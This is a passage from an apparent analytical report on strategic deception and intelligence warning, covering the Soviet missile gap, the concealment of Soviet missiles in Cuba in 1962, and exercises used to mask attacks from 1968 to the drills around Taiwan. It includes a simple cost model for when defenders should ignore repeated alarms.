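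Bird and Bird say that only full coverage of the possible launch areas could prove that there was no large force. The September drafters ruled one out with less, claiming good coverage of just over half of the likely areas. Ruling out a large force takes much less coverage than ruling out a small one. A force of 200 launchers would need 25 complexes if each had eight launchers, as the drafters assumed for new sites. If these were spread evenly, photographs of half the area should show about 12. The drafters knew of five confirmed or possible complexes, and some of the sites were still under construction.

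### Soviet deception or American guesswork?

Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, treat the missile claims as a Soviet attempt to deceive the West for political gain. Penkovsky's reports support this view, and so does the September estimate, which said Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Direct evidence of Soviet intentions is scarce, however. Mihalka, in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, argues that analysts therefore have to compare what the Soviets claimed with what they deployed. Khrushchev claimed mass production in February 1959 but had four launchers in mid-1960, which is hard to explain as ordinary optimism.

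Kaplan puts more of the blame on the American services. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, and the Air Force would get most of the money. The 500 figure supports his view, because it dates from more than a year before Khrushchev claimed mass production and matches the number in the discredited bomber estimates. All the services heard the same Soviet boasts, but the Army and Navy forecast a quarter as many launchers for mid-1961 as the Air Force did. The Army and Navy had their own interests, since they competed with the Air Force for funds. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb, so stubbornness may explain why the Navy's forecast was nearly right.

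Service budgets explain why the estimates differed better than they explain why all of them were too high. The CIA had no missile budget to defend, yet it forecast 150 launchers when there would be four. Parkinson and Potter attribute the error to the continued testing of the first Soviet ICBM, which they call the strongest evidence available at the time. CIA analysts also shared the Air Force's belief that Moscow wanted a large force aimed at the United States. Khrushchev's claims reinforced that belief, much as Fortitude reinforced German expectations about Calais, and Soviet secrecy kept the Americans from correcting it. The case for Soviet deception is weaker for the bombers. Even if the circling story is true, the deception was limited to one afternoon's flying, and the estimates also depended on the Americans' own assumptions about a learning curve, a second shift and a second factory.

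### How the bluff rebounded

The United States responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. It deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959, and Bird and Bird think the country was ahead of the Soviet Union by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM test were real, so the Americans would have built more missiles even without Khrushchev's boasting. But his claims strengthened the people in Washington who wanted the largest buildup, and left the Soviet Union further behind.

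Khrushchev's bluff also failed at a bad time for him, during the 1961 Berlin crisis. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had long promoted the missile gap, published the estimate's main finding in the *Washington Post*. A later CIA study lists false missile claims among several Soviet schemes to make up for strategic weakness. It also lists the 1962 deployment of missiles to Cuba, which it describes as an alternative to a crash ICBM program.

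### What a display is worth

A flypast shows that an aircraft exists and that its owner wants observers to see it. It is poor evidence of how many the owner has, because a government with a small fleet can fly every aircraft and one with a large fleet can fly the same number, so the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1. The Air Force's doubling rule would have been reasonable at a base on an ordinary day, when about half the aircraft might be fit to fly, but at a parade the Soviets chose what the attachés would count. Public demonstrations by AI developers warrant similar caution.

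Analysts have to check production through a channel that the other side does not control. The Soviets could have painted false tail numbers on their bombers, but they seem not to have considered that the Americans would read them. Radar in Turkey tracked missile tests whether or not Moscow announced them, and Corona photographed places that no attaché could visit.

The channel must also measure what analysts are trying to estimate. The radar counted missile tests accurately, but analysts still went wrong when they inferred the number of launchers from them. Factory floor space showed how much the Soviets could build, which was far more than they did build. In an annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that its bomber figures rested mainly on good information about production and units in service, while its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas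 about how Soviet planners thought.

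## Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

Eight months after American satellites exposed his boasts about Soviet missiles, Khrushchev decided to put missiles within reach of the United States in Cuba, where an American-backed invasion by Cuban exiles had failed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The plan called for 40 medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, with 20 more in reserve. According to *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (Absher, 2009), this would have doubled the number of Soviet nuclear missiles able to hit the American mainland. Khrushchev had to hide the missiles until after the American elections in November, when he planned to announce them and expected President Kennedy to accept them.

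### The layers of Operation Anadyr

*Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) draws heavily on the memoirs of Anatoli Gribkov, a general who helped plan the operation. At first only five officers worked on it. A colonel with good penmanship wrote out the proposal so that no secretary would see it. From May to October the planners transmitted no messages about the deployment, even in code, and couriers carried everything by hand.

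American intelligence later found one possible trace of this stage, according to *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal post-mortem. The trace was a personal message, intercepted on April 11, to a Russian in Cuba who had previously been at a Soviet missile test range. Khrushchev dated his decision to May, so even this message may be a coincidence.

The General Staff named the operation after a river in the far northeast of the Soviet Union, to suggest an Arctic exercise. Officers told the troops they were going to a cold region, and told the missile engineers they would be taking missiles to an Arctic island. Many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. After reaching Cuba, one general asked Gribkov what the winter clothing was for.

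The ships left from eight ports that the Soviets had closed to Westerners. Soldiers waiting to board could not write, telephone or leave the area. Each captain learned his destination only at set coordinates in the Atlantic, where he opened a sealed envelope with a KGB officer beside him. Crews put metal sheets around crated weapons to defeat infrared photography, and parked tractors and harvesters on the top deck. The soldiers stayed below deck, in heat that reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit, except when small groups came up for air at night.

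The Soviets used two cover stories. The first was agricultural aid. The commander of the Soviet missile forces visited Castro in May as "Engineer Petrov", in a delegation of agricultural experts, and officers flew in later as irrigation specialists. Radio Moscow spoke of wheat, machine tools and fertilizer. The second story, that the Soviet Union was helping Cuba defend itself, was much better because it was mostly true. The Soviets were sending anti-aircraft missiles, fighters and coastal defenses, and Cuba had good reason to want them.

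On September 4 Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, assured Attorney General Robert Kennedy that Moscow would place no offensive weapons in Cuba. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, Dobrynin did not know this was false because Moscow had lied to him too. The Soviet news agency repeated the assurance a week later. Soviet officials also hinted that the next confrontation would be over Berlin, late in the year. In hindsight, Lehman considered these hints a diplomatic smokescreen.

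### What American intelligence could see

Analysts first noticed unusual Soviet shipping to Cuba, but they could not tell from the number of ships what was in the holds. On August 4 the President's daily intelligence summary reported eleven Soviet ships on their way to Havana, probably with arms. Five days later it listed 32 vessels, and by late September it listed more than 100 voyages, about 85 of them probably carrying military equipment. As late as August 29 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the traffic probably reflected growing trade. But some American experts suspected that the freighter *Poltava* carried ballistic missiles, because the Soviets tended to deliver them on ships of its type, which had large hatches.

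Refugees and agents supplied some of the missing information. The CIA questioned Cuban refugees at a center in Opa Locka, near Miami, and by mid-August their reports had helped analysts locate construction sites that looked like bases for surface-to-air missiles. On August 29 a U-2 photographed at least seven such sites in western Cuba, all for the SA-2, the type of missile that had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960.

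The photographs discredited the farming story, though Absher, who worked on Cuba in the CIA's Office of National Estimates, says nobody he knew there had believed it. But they also calmed officials, who saw them as confirming an estimate of August 1 that had already allowed for air-defense missiles. Lehman thinks this confirmation may have reduced the urgency Kennedy had created a week earlier, when he ordered studies of what missiles in Cuba would mean.

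The SA-2s also gave analysts an innocent explanation for reports of other missiles, since an untrained observer can't easily tell which kind of missile is under a canvas cover. Refugee reports had led analysts to mark four farms near Sagua la Grande as suspected missile sites. The August 29 photographs showed an SA-2 site nearby, and the analysts changed the target card to say so. The Soviets later built a ballistic missile site in the same area. Lehman notes that analysts could easily have attributed any report of it to the SA-2s, though no such report arrived.

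### True reports from sources nobody trusted

A government that cannot prevent leaks can try to direct them through people the other side already distrusts. Hansen says that in 1962 the Soviets and Cubans passed accurate information about the missile deployment to anti-Castro groups in Miami and their newspapers, expecting the CIA to dismiss it because of its source. Cuban intelligence had also intercepted about 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, and in late September it let them continue to Miami.

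The method depends on the observer judging a report by its source. If émigrés tell missile stories whether or not there are missiles, one more story has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The CIA had good grounds for thinking they did, because its files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, and every one was false or a misreading of something else. Given that record, an analyst would have had reason to treat the true report of September as another false one.

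The evidence that anyone planned this is thin, because it comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer. Hansen cautions in a note that no other officer of that service had published an account. Absher denies that the CIA ignored the émigrés and says that some of its best reports came from exiles and refugees. The letters also reached Miami too late to have much effect. The Cubans were taking a risk, because 17,000 letters could have given a patient reader many independent sightings.

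Two reports survived the screening because of their detail. On September 12 someone in Havana saw a convoy carrying long objects under canvas, and told interrogators they resembled SS-4s, Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley 2022) gives their length as 65 to 70 feet, far too long for an SA-2. A second observer reported a convoy heading toward San Cristóbal, west of Havana, and the details matched well enough that analysts suspected both people had seen the same trucks. Keeley attributes the reports to CIA agents on the island, while Lehman traces both to the Opa Locka center. If Lehman is right, the warning came through a channel that the Cubans supposedly thought they had ruined.

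Neither report was in Washington when the intelligence agencies had to say what they thought the Soviets were doing.

### The September estimate

On September 19 the agencies approved, without dissent, a special estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They reasoned that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political advantage and was arming it to deter an American invasion. Offensive missiles would help the Soviets militarily but might provoke the invasion they wanted to prevent. As far as the drafters knew, Moscow had never placed such missiles even in its Eastern European satellites. They judged a submarine base more likely than missiles, but considered both incompatible with Soviet policy.

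Sherman Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates, defended its September 19 estimate in a classified essay, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He admitted that "we came down on the wrong side" but denied that his staff had ignored evidence. Observers had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before the missiles were discovered. Kent thought that two or possibly three of these "should have stopped the clock", but none of those had arrived by September 19. He rejected the alternative of always predicting the worst, because readers would soon stop listening or take drastic and mistaken action. His analysts had expected Khrushchev to follow the cautious pattern of Soviet policy, which he broke, and Kent wrote that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

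Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds an untested assumption in this reasoning, that the Soviets understood how strongly Americans felt about Castro. He also points out that Kent never mentions deception, which seems to me a more serious problem. The drafters asked whether Moscow would accept the risk of provoking the United States, but assumed that Washington would learn of the missiles in time to react. Khrushchev thought he could hide them until they were ready, so the risk looked much smaller to him. An analyst who had asked how well the Soviets might expect to hide the missiles could have reached a different answer without any new evidence about Soviet willingness to take risks.

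There was also some evidence that the Soviets would take risks. In August, during a crisis over West New Guinea, they had let their own crews take submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. Lehman faults the drafters for still thinking in terms of slow, routine aid programs, when the Cuban shipments were already moving much faster and Soviet soldiers were very probably manning the new sites.

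### McCone's dissent

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with the agency's analysts. He raised the possibility of ballistic missiles on August 10 and several more times that month, then continued to argue the point by cable from his honeymoon in France. "Difficult for me to rationalize extensive costly defenses being established in Cuba," he wrote on September 10. The SA-2 antiaircraft missiles did not seem to be protecting airfields, so he concluded that the Soviets were using them to keep American planes from seeing something else.

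Before the estimate went out, Kent asked everyone on his staff for an opinion, down to the most junior Cuba analyst. Absher, who was in the room, recalls that nobody supported McCone. McCone had no secret source, and his argument was weaker than its success suggests. The Soviets had also sold SA-2s to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia without sending ballistic missiles after them, so the air defenses alone were weak evidence either way. McCone also expected the ballistic missiles to come only after the air defenses were complete. Officials in Washington who discussed the danger assumed the same, which let them think they had time. The first ballistic missiles had reached Cuba two days before McCone sent that cable.

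However, his September 7 request for frequent repeat flights over Cuba was right, because the flights would have tested his theory whatever its merits.

### The gap in U-2 coverage

U-2 flights over Cuba became less useful in September. On August 30 a U-2 strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and about a week later China shot down a U-2 operated by Taiwan. At a White House meeting on September 10, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to long flights over Cuba, where SA-2s might now shoot one down, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed. The group settled on four shorter flights that would avoid the known SA-2 sites. Two would stay outside Cuban airspace, and the other two would cross the island's edges quickly.

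The SA-2s thus limited U-2 reconnaissance, largely as McCone thought they were meant to, without firing a shot and probably before they could have fired one. On October 4 he questioned the restriction on flights, arguing in part that the sites were almost certainly not yet operational. Clouds also covered the remaining target areas on 20 of the 26 available days, delaying completion of the four flights until October 7. No U-2 photographed the San Cristóbal area between August 29 and October 14.

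Many of the people who relied on the photographs did not know this. Absher recalls that the estimates staff assumed the U-2 had flown and found nothing. The analysts thus took the lack of photographs, which their own government had caused, as evidence that nothing was there. Kent argued in his defense that aerial photography had repeatedly "made fools of ground observers", but there were no photographs of western Cuba from September to check the observers' reports against.

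CIA officers were also under orders not to publish reports of missile bases until photo interpreters had checked them. Few Cuba analysts were cleared to know where the U-2s flew, so they could wait for confirmation that was not coming. After the estimate, a second ban kept the convoy reports out of intelligence publications altogether, to prevent leaks on a politically explosive subject.

The analysts could still ask for photographs. Between October 1 and 3 they filled out a target card for a restricted area bounded by four towns, including San Cristóbal, and asked for a search with "particular attention to SS-4". On October 9 the officials who approved the flights made the area their first priority, and Kennedy agreed. Clouds delayed the mission until October 14. The pilot, Major Richard Heyser, flew at an angle to his assigned track, but the two courses happened to cross over San Cristóbal.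 He took 928 photographs in six minutes.

The table follows the missiles and the reports about them, using Lehman's dates where accounts differ by a few days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 7–8 | The first missile equipment reaches Cuba |
| September 12 | An observer in Havana sees the convoy |
| September 17 | Earliest date when a photograph might show missile equipment at San Cristóbal |
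| September 19 | The agencies approve the estimate |
| September 21 | The CIA circulates the first convoy report |
| September 27 | The second convoy report arrives |
| October 1–3 | Analysts prepare the target card |
| October 14 | A U-2 photographs the site |
| October 15–16 | Interpreters identify the missiles and officials tell Kennedy |

The missiles had been in Cuba for just over five weeks when they were discovered. Better coverage might have revealed them up to four weeks earlier, though the weather makes a shorter gain more likely. It would not have corrected the estimate, because a U-2 flight over San Cristóbal before September 17 would have found no missile equipment there.

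### What the Americans still missed

The rest of the Soviet operation remained hidden after American intelligence found the launch sites. According to Hansen, about 41,900 Soviet military personnel were in Cuba by late October, four times the American estimate. The troops had crossed the ocean below deck, come ashore in civilian clothes and kept almost complete radio silence.

The Soviets had also brought nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Absher lists coastal-defense cruise missiles with nuclear warheads, six bombs for light bombers, and 12 warheads for the short-range rockets that NATO called FROGs. The Soviet commander had oral permission to use these battlefield weapons if he lost contact with Moscow during an invasion, but Moscow withdrew that permission hours before Kennedy announced the discovery on October 22. The CIA never established where the Soviets kept the warheads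 for the 36 medium-range missiles. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* reports that photo interpreters wrongly settled on a guarded facility near the port of Mariel.

These mistakes could have mattered more than the late discovery. Absher believes the United States was 48 to 72 hours from bombing and invading Cuba when Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to remove the missiles. The invading troops would have met a force that was much larger than their commanders expected and had nuclear weapons.

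### Success, near-failure or luck?

In February 1963 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the deployment a "near-total intelligence surprise". Government histories have been kinder. *Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by NGA, which inherited the photo interpreters' work, says the discovery of the missiles "didn't happen by luck". Keeley, a CIA historian, argues that the agents should be judged only on what they reported once there were missiles to see, and thinks that by that standard they "could not have performed much better". War on the Rocks describes the episode as a "near-failure".

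The Cuban case seems best described as a near-failure of warning. Agents, refugees and analysts took about three weeks to turn a sighting on a road into a target for aerial photography, which was impressive given that some sources had to write in secret ink. Luck may have helped the pilot pass over San Cristóbal, but it cannot explain why the U-2 was sent there. However, only McCone warned Kennedy that the missiles were likely to come, and the rest of the government learned of them when some were within weeks of being ready. Hansen thinks that analysts trained to look for deception could have uncovered the plan "long before" the October flight. They might have forecast it, but they could hardly have proved it much earlier, because there was almost nothing in Cuba to find until September.

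The Soviets also made the photo interpreters' job easier than necessary. They had shielded crates from infrared cameras during the Atlantic crossing, but they set up the missiles in open country without camouflage netting.

### Why the launch sites were easy to see

The missiles were harder to hide at their launch sites than at sea, partly for physical reasons. A ship's hold could conceal a missile, but an SS-4 site had concrete slabs, fuel trucks, several buildings and hundreds of meters of thick cable. Soviet doctrine called for hiding such sites in woods, but Cuba had mostly scattered palms and low brush. Sharaf Rashidov, the Soviet politician who led the May delegation, had claimed the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Gribkov thought only someone with no military experience could believe that.

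Nobody seems to have overruled Rashidov, possibly because the planning was so secret that few specialists knew the destination and could object. The officers in Moscow could dictate every detail of a sea voyage, but the missile units built their own sites in a hurry. Heitchue (2022) attributes the lack of camouflage to the units following standard practice. Standard practice also made the sites recognizable, because the Americans had satellite pictures of missile bases in the Soviet Union and copies of the missile manuals from their spy Penkovsky.

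The planners may also have trusted the SA-2s to keep the U-2s away, as McCone supposed, although no SA-2 stopped Heyser's flight. Most of the security around the sites was directed at people on the ground. The Soviets evicted residents, restricted whole districts and moved equipment at night, which kept observers from describing what was being built. But the CIA also learned where to look from the restrictions, since observers had reported that the area on the target card was closed. The troops did not cover the missiles with nets and mud-daubed canvas until after Kennedy had publicly announced their presence.

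## Exercises and false alarms before an attack, 1968 to the present

An army about to invade a neighbor is much harder to hide than the missiles the Soviets sent to Cuba inside ships, and since 1968 several attackers have presented their preparations as exercises. Such exercises can both disguise the purpose of a buildup and, when repeated, accustom the defender to seeing one.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

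Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968 and began allowing freer speech and real elections. That summer the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, held a series of exercises that a CIA overview (2009) describes as a mask for the build-up against him. In late June, headquarters and signals units from four countries exercised inside Czechoslovakia. A supply exercise called Niemen ran from July 23 to August 10, and an air defense exercise followed from August 11 to 20.

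The Niemen exercise worried American analysts most. The Soviets recalled reservists for it, requisitioned civilian transport and mobilized forces from Latvia to Ukraine, and the exercise provided an innocent explanation for all three.

The CIA said at the time that the exercises might be preparations to intervene. In early August its military analysts reported that the Soviet high command appeared to have finished those preparations in about two weeks. But most American analysts expected Moscow to hold back. In May the agency had interpreted Soviet troop movements as threats meant to make Dubček slow his reforms. Stalin had made a similar assumption about the German army in 1941. In 1968 the assumption was partly right, because by the CIA's account the Soviet leaders did not decide to invade until August 18.

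Western intelligence also lost sight of some of the troops. Most Soviet units left Czechoslovakia by the end of July but stopped just across the border, and their route signs stayed up behind them. The Pike Committee, a House of Representatives panel that investigated American intelligence in 1975, found that for the first two weeks of August US agencies could not locate a Soviet combat formation that had moved into northern Poland. A satellite photographed packed airfields and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones, but its film capsule did not come down until after the invasion.

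On August 20 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told President Johnson about an emergency meeting of the Soviet leadership. Helms took the meeting as a sign of invasion. Johnson thought it was about arms talks that the two governments planned to announce the next day. Helms had not heard of the talks. About 250,000 troops crossed the border that night, and according to the Pike Committee, Johnson learned of the invasion from Ambassador Dobrynin.

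The CIA overview claims that Johnson could hardly have received more warning. But NATO's Military Committee concluded that "not a single evaluation" had predicted the invasion, according to Wiegrefe's *Western Spies Were Out in the Cold*. Both judgments can be true, because analysts said all summer that the Soviets could invade but never said that they would. *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, a National Security Agency history in the Cryptologic Almanac, cites a scholar who thought the warning system the Pentagon later built would almost certainly have produced a warning by August 19. That may be too generous, since the people who built the system knew that the Soviets had invaded.

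The exercises would have shortened the warning even if nobody had believed the cover story, because they let the Soviets complete the visible preparations before deciding to invade. After August 18, there was little left to observe except a military radio blackout across Central Europe.

### October 1973

Egypt lost the Sinai peninsula to Israel in 1967 and wanted it back. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called these beliefs "the Concept". It gave analysts a simple indicator to watch, the delivery of those aircraft or missiles.

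According to the Concept, Egypt would fight only if it could expect to win. On May 31, 1973, the US State Department's intelligence bureau suggested a different motive in a memorandum that the Pike Committee later quoted. The bureau argued that President Anwar Sadat did not expect to defeat Israel, but that even limited fighting might force the great powers to impose a settlement. Egypt did not need the missing weapons for such a war. The bureau put the chance of war by autumn at better than even if diplomacy stayed deadlocked. By September 30 it had abandoned this view and thought the political climate in the Arab states made a major attack unlikely.

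Egypt had meanwhile repeatedly called up reservists, exercised near the Suez Canal and sent the men home. In the spring, amid reports of an imminent attack, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a long and costly increase in the army's readiness. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely. No attack came, which made Elazar's decision look like a waste of money and Zeira's judgment look sound.

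On October 1 the Egyptian army began an exercise called Tahrir 41, which the Egyptian press said would end on October 7. Syria was also massing forces opposite the Golan Heights. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks in forward positions, compared with 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, compared with two. Zeira's deputy, Aryeh Shalev, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise. He reminded her that his directorate had been right in May, and judged the risk of war to be low. But Syria's forward deployment was much larger than in May, so the earlier false alarm was a poor guide to the October build-up.

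Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, one day before the exercise was due to end.

### Egyptian deception or Israeli error?

Itai Shapira, a former Israeli intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, counts 1973 among the strategic deceptions that worked by reinforcing what the victim already believed, in line with Magruder's principle. Egypt had little to invent, because its army really was on maneuvers and the Israelis, relying on the Concept, already expected nothing more.

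Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at Haifa University, puts more of the blame on a few Israelis. In Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, he attributes the failure to the leaders' certainty that they would get at least 48 hours' warning, enough time to call up the reserves. They relied on the "special means", listening devices in Egypt that, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), picked up telephone and cable traffic and even conversations in the rooms where the equipment stood. A few months before the war, one device fell into Egyptian hands. Israeli officials then restricted the use of the others, and only Zeira could order them switched on.

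As the signs of war accumulated, Elazar and Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, asked Zeira whether he had activated the devices. According to Bar-Joseph, as The Forward reports, Zeira said yes but had left them off because he did not expect a war and did not want to risk exposing them. Israel's leaders were therefore reassured by the lack of warning from devices that were switched off, much as American analysts in 1962 had been reassured by U-2 flights that never happened. Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) calls this the missing link between how much Israel knew and how late it mobilized. The warning its leaders did receive came the night before the attack from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official spying for Israel.

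The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, also held individuals responsible and recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and several of their subordinates. Its report made the Concept notorious. An essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune objects that analysts must always choose a working assumption, and that some of those assumptions will be wrong. The role of the devices is still in dispute. Raz examines in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors, and how likely the devices were to provide a warning that could have prevented the surprise.

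American analysts made the same mistake, though they did not work for Zeira. According to the Pike Committee, the CIA had obtained vital evidence of Arab intentions and timing by late September. Analysts disbelieved it, partly because sources had been reporting an imminent attack since May, which the official post-mortem called an element of "cry wolf". Contempt for Arab soldiers also influenced them. A CIA handbook had said that the Arab fighting man lacked the physical and cultural qualities for effective service. Two days before the war, a National Security Agency briefer insisted that hostilities were imminent, and General Daniel Graham answered that his staff had reported a "ho-hum" day. On the morning of the attack, the Watch Committee, where Grabo worked, found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive.

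The Americans often deferred to Israeli intelligence, so their failure is not independent evidence, but it still makes it hard to put all the blame on Zeira. Analysts in both countries believed that Egypt would not fight, and Egyptian deception had little to do with that belief. The exercises probably mattered most in the final week, when they gave analysts an easy reason to dismiss what they were seeing. Zeira's mistake may have kept Israel from finding out in time, if the devices would have picked up anything.

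### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

A defender who stops reacting to exercises may be reasoning correctly. Suppose a full alert causes a loss of 1 unit, and an attack causes a loss 10 units larger if the army is unready. An alert is then worthwhile only when the chance of attack exceeds 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

In the invented case from the start of the report, attacks come in 5% of periods, and the sign appears before 80% of attacks. The table compares the defender's costs over 100 periods when the sign is rare in quiet periods with the costs when exercises have made it common.

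| Sign appears in | Chance of attack when seen | Cost of alerting at every sign | Cost of never alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of quiet periods | 30% | 23.5 | 50 |
| 50% of quiet periods | 8% | 61.5 | 50 |

In the first row, the army goes on alert 13 or 14 times and suffers one attack that comes without the sign. In the second row, it goes on alert 51 or 52 times, which is worse than accepting five surprise attacks. The defender should stop responding to the sign once it appears in more than about 38% of quiet periods.

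False alarms can also raise the threshold for acting. If the last alert embarrassed the leadership and the next one therefore seems twice as damaging, the chance of attack has to reach 20% before anyone acts. The adversary then needs to produce the sign in only about 17% of quiet periods. Elazar's alert in the spring of 1973 may have had this effect.

However, the calculation treats the 5% as fixed, but an attacker chooses when to attack. Once he sees that the defender ignores exercises, he has more reason to attack under cover of one. If this raises the chance of attack from 5% to just 6.5%, the defender should go back to full alerts, even if the sign appears in half of all quiet periods.

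A cheaper, partial alert would help. If it costs a quarter as much as a full alert and prevents half of the extra damage, it is worthwhile at a 5% chance of attack, so the defender could justify one at every exercise. Israel's position was worse than the example suggests, because most of its soldiers were reservists with civilian jobs, while Egypt kept a large standing force near the canal.

### How strong is the cry-wolf effect?

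The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory by threatening volunteers with an electric shock, calling it off and then threatening them again. He reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984) that the second threat produced weaker physical signs of fear. This is good evidence that people fear a threat less after an earlier one was canceled, but it does not show that they would decide to ignore a warning.

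Between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is a serious effect, but its size suggests that most people kept responding to warnings.

Other research on tornadoes has given mixed results. One difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a false alarm (Trainor 2015). A forecaster may count a warning as correct if the tornado touches down in the next town, while a resident whose street it missed may not. The Israeli alert of 1973 is similarly hard to classify. If Egypt had been ready to attack that spring and held off because Israel was prepared, the alert succeeded even though it looked like a false alarm.

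The National Weather Service points out that forecasters could reduce false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but more tornadoes would then strike without one. Intelligence services face the same trade-off, but an adversary, unlike a tornado, can wait to attack until people have stopped listening to warnings. Intelligence officers may also be more reluctant than the public to respond to the next alarm, because they have to justify their response to the last one.

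### Hamas trained in public

On October 7, 2023, Hamas and other armed groups broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 240 hostages. They had rehearsed much of the attack publicly. Israel National News, citing a BBC investigation, reports that in December 2020 Hamas's leader announced the first of four joint drills called Strong Pillar, and that ten armed factions took part in the training. *Hamas practiced in plain sight* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) describes a video of the last drill, posted on September 12, 2023, in which fighters blasted through a replica of the border gate and moved through a full-scale mock Israeli town.

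Israel knew about the drills. Israeli media reported them, and in April 2023 the Israeli air force bombed the site of the first one, according to VINnews, which also drew on the BBC. Israeli intelligence had also had a Hamas invasion plan for more than a year but dismissed it as aspirational. Four days before the attack, a soldier watching the border saw an unusually large exercise, which security personnel filed as "just another training", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF observer identified Hamas training exercises four days before Oct. 7*.

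Some people did object. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes a sergeant in Israeli signals intelligence who wrote that the plan was no longer only on paper. It also quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." According to The Conversation, border guards warned that Hamas was rehearsing hostage-taking under a senior commander, and an officer dismissed the warning in nearly the same words.

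Avner Barnea's *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard* nevertheless finds that Israel had "no concrete warning". That is defensible if a concrete warning must include a date, because the reports described what Hamas was practicing but not when it would act.

It is less clear that Hamas meant the drills to condition the Israelis. Milburn argues in *Blowing off Steam* that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, knew Israel would detect the exercises and counted on it to dismiss them as bravado. This is plausible, but a force that plans to storm a fortified border has to train for it anyway, and the videos were also useful as propaganda. The drills could have dulled Israeli reactions even if Hamas did not intend them to.

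The officers seem to have disbelieved the scenario itself, since frequency alone does not explain why they dismissed the drills. Training in general was routine in Gaza, but there had been only four Strong Pillar drills in almost three years, and rehearsing the capture of Israeli towns is more distinctive than firing at targets. Wirtz's *Theory of Surprise* explains this disbelief with a paradox from Handel. A very risky attack looks foolish to a stronger opponent, who therefore discounts the signs of it, and this makes the attack less risky. Many Israeli officials thought that Hamas was deterred and could not hope to gain from a major war, which is close to what their predecessors had thought about Egypt.

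### Exercises around Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and regularly sends ships and aircraft around it. In February 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, said China was very close to the point where "the fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning" (Taipei Times, 2025). He said the Chinese army's summer exercise had grown from one brigade in 2021 to six in 2022 and 42 in 2024, and that the 2024 exercise also involved 150 naval vessels and 200 amphibious assault craft (Defense One, 2025).

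The largest drills have also become harder to anticipate. In late December 2025 China held Justice Mission 2025, which reportedly began less than an hour after China announced it (The Aviationist, 2025). The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes it as a rehearsal of parts of a campaign to isolate Taiwan, with naval and coast guard ships practicing a blockade. China's aircraft carriers did not take part. The Taiwan Security Monitor counts it as the fifth round of joint exercises since Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and says it included the closest live fire to Taiwan so far.

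Paparo's concern is justified for the daily flights and patrols, which are now too common for an analyst to learn much from them. Major joint exercises are still rare enough, at five rounds in about 40 months, that Taiwan and the United States can raise their readiness at least partially each time without exhausting their forces. That would become much harder if China held one every month.

The danger also depends on what China might attempt. A blockade could begin with roughly the ships already exercising, so an observer might see little change before China announced it was real. An invasion would require far more shipping, fuel, ammunition and medical supplies than a two-day drill, and China would have to assemble them somewhere. But the summer exercises are growing toward that scale, and as in 1968, an army that has finished its preparations under the name of an exercise can wait for a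 political decision and then move within days.

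## How often deception is used and how often it works

Most of the deceptions described so far are famous because they worked. They show how deception can succeed, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, since historians write less about the failures. Measuring the success rate requires a large sample of operations, including unremarkable ones. Barton Whaley, who attributed the surprise of 1941 to German deception, made the first large attempt to collect such a sample.

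### Whaley's 168 operations

Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) studied 168 military operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. He meant the main group of 68 to include every known case of strategic surprise or deception at the start of a war, campaign or major battle. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples of surprise or deception and, for contrast, picked 53 battles that he knew had involved neither.

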